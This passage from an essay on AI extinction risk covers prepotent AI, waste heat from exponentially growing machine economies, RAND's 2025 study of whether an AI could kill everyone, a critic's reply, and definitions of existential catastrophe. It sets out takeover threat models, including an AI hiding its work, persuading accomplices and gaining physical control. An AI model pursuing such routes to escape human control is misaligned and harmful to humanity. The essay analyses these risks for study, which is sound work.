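over 50 years: 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

over 1,000 years: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Reliable organisations also answer to outsiders who can investigate a near miss and shut down a plant until its managers fix the problem, but nobody could shut down a prepotent AI. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take this risk when people could build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent.

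Humans might be less likely to survive losing control to a limited AI than to a superintelligence. Keeping the Earth habitable requires monitoring its air, water, crops and diseases, and responding to unexpected problems. A superintelligence with the right goals could presumably do this, but a self-copying machine with one skill could not, so people would survive it only if its growth happened to stop in time.

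### Waste heat

A system might make the Earth uninhabitable without attacking anyone, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated how this heat would affect an Earth-like planet if energy use kept growing exponentially.

The Earth receives an average of 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects about 100 of them back into space, according to Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*. It therefore absorbs about 240 watts per square metre. Waste heat equal to 1% of that would be 2.4 watts per square metre, about three-fifths of the effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide, which Forster and colleagues put at 3.93 watts. Their best estimate is that a doubling eventually warms the planet by 3°C, so the waste heat would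 eventually warm it by about 1.8°C.

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is a steady 19 terawatts, or about 0.037 watts per square metre. The number of doublings needed to reach 2.4 watts is:

log₂(2.4 ÷ 0.037) ≈ 6

Human energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025. At that rate, it would take about 250 years to double six times, whereas a machine economy that doubled every year would take six years.

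A rise of 1.8°C would not kill everyone. Balbi and Lingam consider three much larger rises. The table shows how many times energy use would have to double from its present level to cause each one. The lower figures are based on Forster and colleagues' estimate of warming, which includes feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. The higher figures are based on Balbi and Lingam's simpler equation, which omits feedbacks and, they say, probably underestimates the warming.

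| Warming | Possible result | Doublings, with feedbacks | Doublings, without feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| 42°C | The Earth begins to lose its liquid water | 10.5 | 12.2 |

These figures are rough, especially the one for 42°C, which is far outside the range that climate scientists normally study. But the errors matter less when growth is exponential, and at one doubling a year the two methods differ by less than two years. The oceans would delay much of the warming, so the machines might produce enough heat to ruin the planet well before people felt the full effect.

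Machines could avoid this result in several ways. Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Even a perfectly black panel heats the planet by only about 30% of the energy it collects. But supplying those 2.4 watts would take some 33 million square kilometres of panels, more than the area of Africa, if they converted 20% of the roughly 185 watts of sunlight that reach each square metre of ground on average. Machines could also expand into space, or reflect some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it.

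The machines' own limits might also stop growth, since hotter air and water make chips harder to cool. But there is no reason to expect those limits to match human ones. This point is the most useful part of the fragility argument, and it doesn't depend on how one counts possible Earths.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who also wrote RAND's study of countermeasures, explained that a team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove this hypothesis. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation did not count unless everybody died.

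They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, and found that human extinction would be hard to bring about, mainly because humans are numerous, widespread and adaptable.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

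Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find them and kill them some other way. The team could not rule out that an AI could do this.

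Ordinary climate change would not be enough to wipe out humanity, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole Earth too hot to live on. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report as calling this "a true extinction threat" and saying it could falsify the team's hypothesis. The report adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

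An attacker could also combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic. People who survived the attack would be less able to withstand the next natural disaster.

RAND's results count against the idea that a clever program could easily exterminate humanity. They also fit the historical record, since humans have survived ice ages and plagues. However, *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some of the Earth's past cataclysms might wipe out humans if they happened now.

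### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. The Observatory argued that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

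This is a fair criticism of the idea that people are safe as long as an AI can't kill them all quickly. But the Dutch example is of limited help, because the occupation lasted five years and ended because powerful countries outside the Netherlands were still fighting. An AI that dominated humanity would have to defeat or deter everyone, and the bombing of one city is little evidence of how hard that would be. The reply also doesn't show how an AI would gain control.

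The Observatory also objects that RAND tried to predict the methods of a superintelligence, which might invent something that nobody at RAND had considered. The objection is weaker for the systems discussed here, because an AI with limited abilities would be more likely to rely on methods that people already know about. RAND's three scenarios are therefore a better guide to what such an AI could do.

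### Which of RAND's requirements need general intelligence?

RAND's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction in these ways unless it had all of the following:

- **The objective of causing extinction.** This takes no intelligence if a person supplies it. An AI that formed and pursued such a goal by itself would need to understand a good deal about the world.
- **Control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons.** Narrow software already runs factories, so access may matter more than breadth. Designing a new pathogen, or organising the secret production of millions of tons of gas, would be much more demanding.
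- **The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing.** This probably takes considerable breadth, because the AI would have to anticipate how many different people would react. Human accomplices could do some of it instead.
- **The ability to keep going without human maintainers.** This is self-sufficiency, which would probably take an industrial system close to general intelligence but might be possible for a very simple machine.

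An AI that met all four requirements on its own would probably be generally intelligent, or close to it. RAND's study is therefore good evidence that a limited AI could not deliberately exterminate humanity without a lot of human help.

It is weaker evidence about a system that people have already failed to stop. Vermeer says that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. In the case of the gases, the AI would need to hide its work only if people could still intervene. It also wouldn't need the objective of killing people if its industry produced the gas or the heat as a side effect. The remaining requirements are physical control and independence from human maintainers, and a self-sufficient machine economy would have both.

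### Extinction, survival and survival in comfort

People could also lose control of the Earth and survive. Machines might leave them a few poor regions or keep them in comfort. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether one uses Critch and Krueger's narrow definition or Bostrom's wider one.

| Outcome | Extinction only | Bostrom's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and only mindless machines remain | Yes | Yes |
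| Everyone dies, but intelligent machines go on to flourish | Yes | Arguably not |
| People survive in misery or in tiny numbers, with no hope of recovery | No | Yes |
| People live comfortably but can never regain control | No | Disputed |
| A benign system helps people to achieve everything they could have achieved alone | No | No, unless control is itself part of their potential |

Bostrom's definition concerns the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth, which might include machines that people built. If those machines flourished, the definition might not cover the death of every human, which most people would still call a catastrophe. The narrow definition is also hard to apply in some cases. For instance, Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would be extinct if everyone replaced their body with a digital copy of their mind.

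Critch uses the term "societal-scale risks" to cover terrible outcomes in which people survive. He doesn't want people working on these outcomes to split over whether such outcomes are worse than extinction.

Comfortable survival might not last. In the nineteenth century, people reduced the American bison from tens of millions to fewer than a thousand. The species survived because some people decided to protect it before it was gone, and there are now several hundred thousand bison, most of them on private ranches. Humans under a system they couldn't influence would depend on it in the same way, and a system never designed to protect them might be unable to reconsider how it treated them.
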